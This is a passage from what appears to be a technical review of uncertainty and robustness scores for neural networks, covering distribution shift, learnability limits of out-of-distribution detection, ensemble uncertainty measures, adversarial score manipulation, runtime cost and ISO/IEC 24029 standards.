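All these methods assume that the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the mix of inputs breaks this assumption. Suppose that, among scans with a certain score, a network is wrong on 2% of the common kind and 40% of a rare kind. If 5% of these scans are of the rare kind, the error rate is 3.9%. At a hospital where 30% of the scans with that score are of the rare kind, the error rate is 13.4%.

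Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such shifts in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*. They trained models to predict material properties, leaving out every compound that contained a particular element. They then calibrated the models' uncertainty on familiar compounds and applied that calibration to the omitted ones.

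Two models that predict formation energy, one trained without fluorine compounds and the other without iron compounds, had average errors of 0.036 and 0.037 electronvolts per atom on familiar test compounds. On the omitted compounds, the average error was 1.091 for fluorine but only 0.064 for iron. The errors on familiar compounds therefore could not be used to predict which model would fail. Calibration of the uncertainty estimates carried over to the omitted compounds in some cases but not others, and it sometimes made the estimates worse than they were without it.

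### Limits on detecting new kinds of input

A user could still rely on the stated error rate if a detector warned them whenever the data shifted. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method trained only on familiar examples can learn to do this for every possible kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the learner's expected error approaches the best that its family of detectors can achieve, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration.

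One obstacle is that the sources of familiar and unfamiliar images can overlap. If both can produce the same image, the best decision about it depends on how common unfamiliar images are, and the training data contain no information about that.

Out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the two sources of data don't overlap. In the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) show that detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to handle all pairs of non-overlapping sources only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The same condition applies when AUROC is the measure of performance.

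Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10^1888 possible greyscale images of 784 pixels. With a single familiar class, the family of detectors would also have to include almost every way of dividing those images into familiar and unfamiliar.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which extra assumptions make detection possible. The last column of the table shows whether a single training set size is enough for all pairs of sources.

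| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable? | One sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A fixed minimum gap between them | Yes | If the familiar data has a known maximum extent |
| No overlap, and a limit on how abruptly the density of one source can change | Yes | If the familiar data has a known maximum extent |
| No overlap, and the familiar data fills a convex set | No, for two or more inputs | No |
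| No overlap, and the familiar data fills a convex set and has a density | Yes | No |

If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is larger than τ, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input is that close, and the detector rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. A detector that uses only activation patterns instead assumes that unfamiliar inputs don't share a pattern with familiar ones. If the training data lies near (3, 1), the input (1000, 1) violates this assumption, however large the gap is. The table also gives reason to be cautious about detectors based on convex hulls, since convexity alone is not enough.

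### Different tasks need different scores

Hofman and colleagues argue that no single measure of uncertainty is best for every task. They compared several measures for models that produce more than one prediction per input, such as ensembles. One measure is positive only if the members disagree about the most likely label. Another, mutual information, compares the probabilities they assign to every label. If one member gives class A a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.51, both choose A. The first measure is therefore zero, but the mutual information is 0.19.

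Mutual information detected unfamiliar images better than label disagreement did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.776 for an ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Label disagreement was better for choosing which images a person should label next to improve the model. For deciding which answers to withhold, the best measure was total uncertainty, which also includes randomness in the labels, computed with the same loss function as the task. Hofman and colleagues caution that the result for unfamiliar images may depend on how the benchmark's test images differ from the training images.

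Tests of the certified radius, which did not include geometric scores, show a similar dependence on the task. On traffic signs, the radius helped separate correct from wrong answers but ranked unfamiliar images the wrong way round after outlier exposure. A rating therefore has to be reported with the task it was tested on.

### Opponents who know the score

An attacker who knows the score can look for inputs that the network gets wrong but that still have a good rating. Suppose the correct answer at (3, 1) is A, and an attacker can move the input by up to 2.5. The attacker can reach (0.5, 1), where the network predicts B and the nearest change of class is at distance 1. The certificate for this wrong answer would be valid. A fair test must therefore include attacks that try to change the answer and improve the score at the same time.

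A high score is weaker evidence of quality when developers have trained the network to raise it. The heavily regularized network that Fromherz and colleagues tested became very stable, but most of its certified answers were wrong.

### Cost in use

A score for every prediction must be computed as fast as the network makes predictions. A camera that takes 30 images per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each one. In the tests by Olber and colleagues, comparing patterns was fast enough for this, but computing the Mahalanobis distance was not. A verification tool that needs minutes per image can help rate a network before release, but it is too slow to rate each prediction as the network makes it.

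Moving a network to other hardware can also change its scores. Many devices use less precise arithmetic, and rounding can turn a unit on or off if its value is close to zero. This changes the activation pattern but barely changes the output.

### What robustness standards require

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural network robustness covers formal methods, which end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion (ISO/IEC, 2023). One of its suggested questions is how large a domain the network's output is stable over. A certified radius partly answers this for a single input, but according to the standard, such local guarantees don't extend to other examples.

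In a draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC (2022) requires a stability criterion to specify the domain it covers and the expected outputs. The criterion must hold throughout that domain, not just on a test set. Two networks can be compared fairly only if they perform the same task and the criterion has the same domain and objective for both. For a distance-based score, specifying the domain would mean fixing the norm and units.

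Part 3 covers statistical methods. The ISO/IEC (2025) draft, which has since reached the final approval stage, describes five approaches: measuring drops in performance, testing specific disturbances, using separability metrics, estimating the probability of failure, and analysing curvature. The number and size of linear regions are not among them.

A region-based score is most similar to a separability metric that estimates how steeply the output can change near an input. The metric uses this estimate to approximate a lower bound on the input change needed to alter the answer, much as d_D divides a lead by a slope. The draft recommends using this metric and curvature only to compare networks, not to assess a single network in absolute terms. For the other three approaches, the organization must choose a threshold before the test. The draft also recommends checking that a network still meets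 its thresholds after a change in numerical precision.

Another of the draft's suggestions, that low entropy across a network's predictions is a sign of robustness, fails the test of dividing the logits. Dividing the small network's logits by 10 raises the entropy at (3, 1) from 0.19 to 0.68, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69, but the nearest change of class is still 1.5 away.
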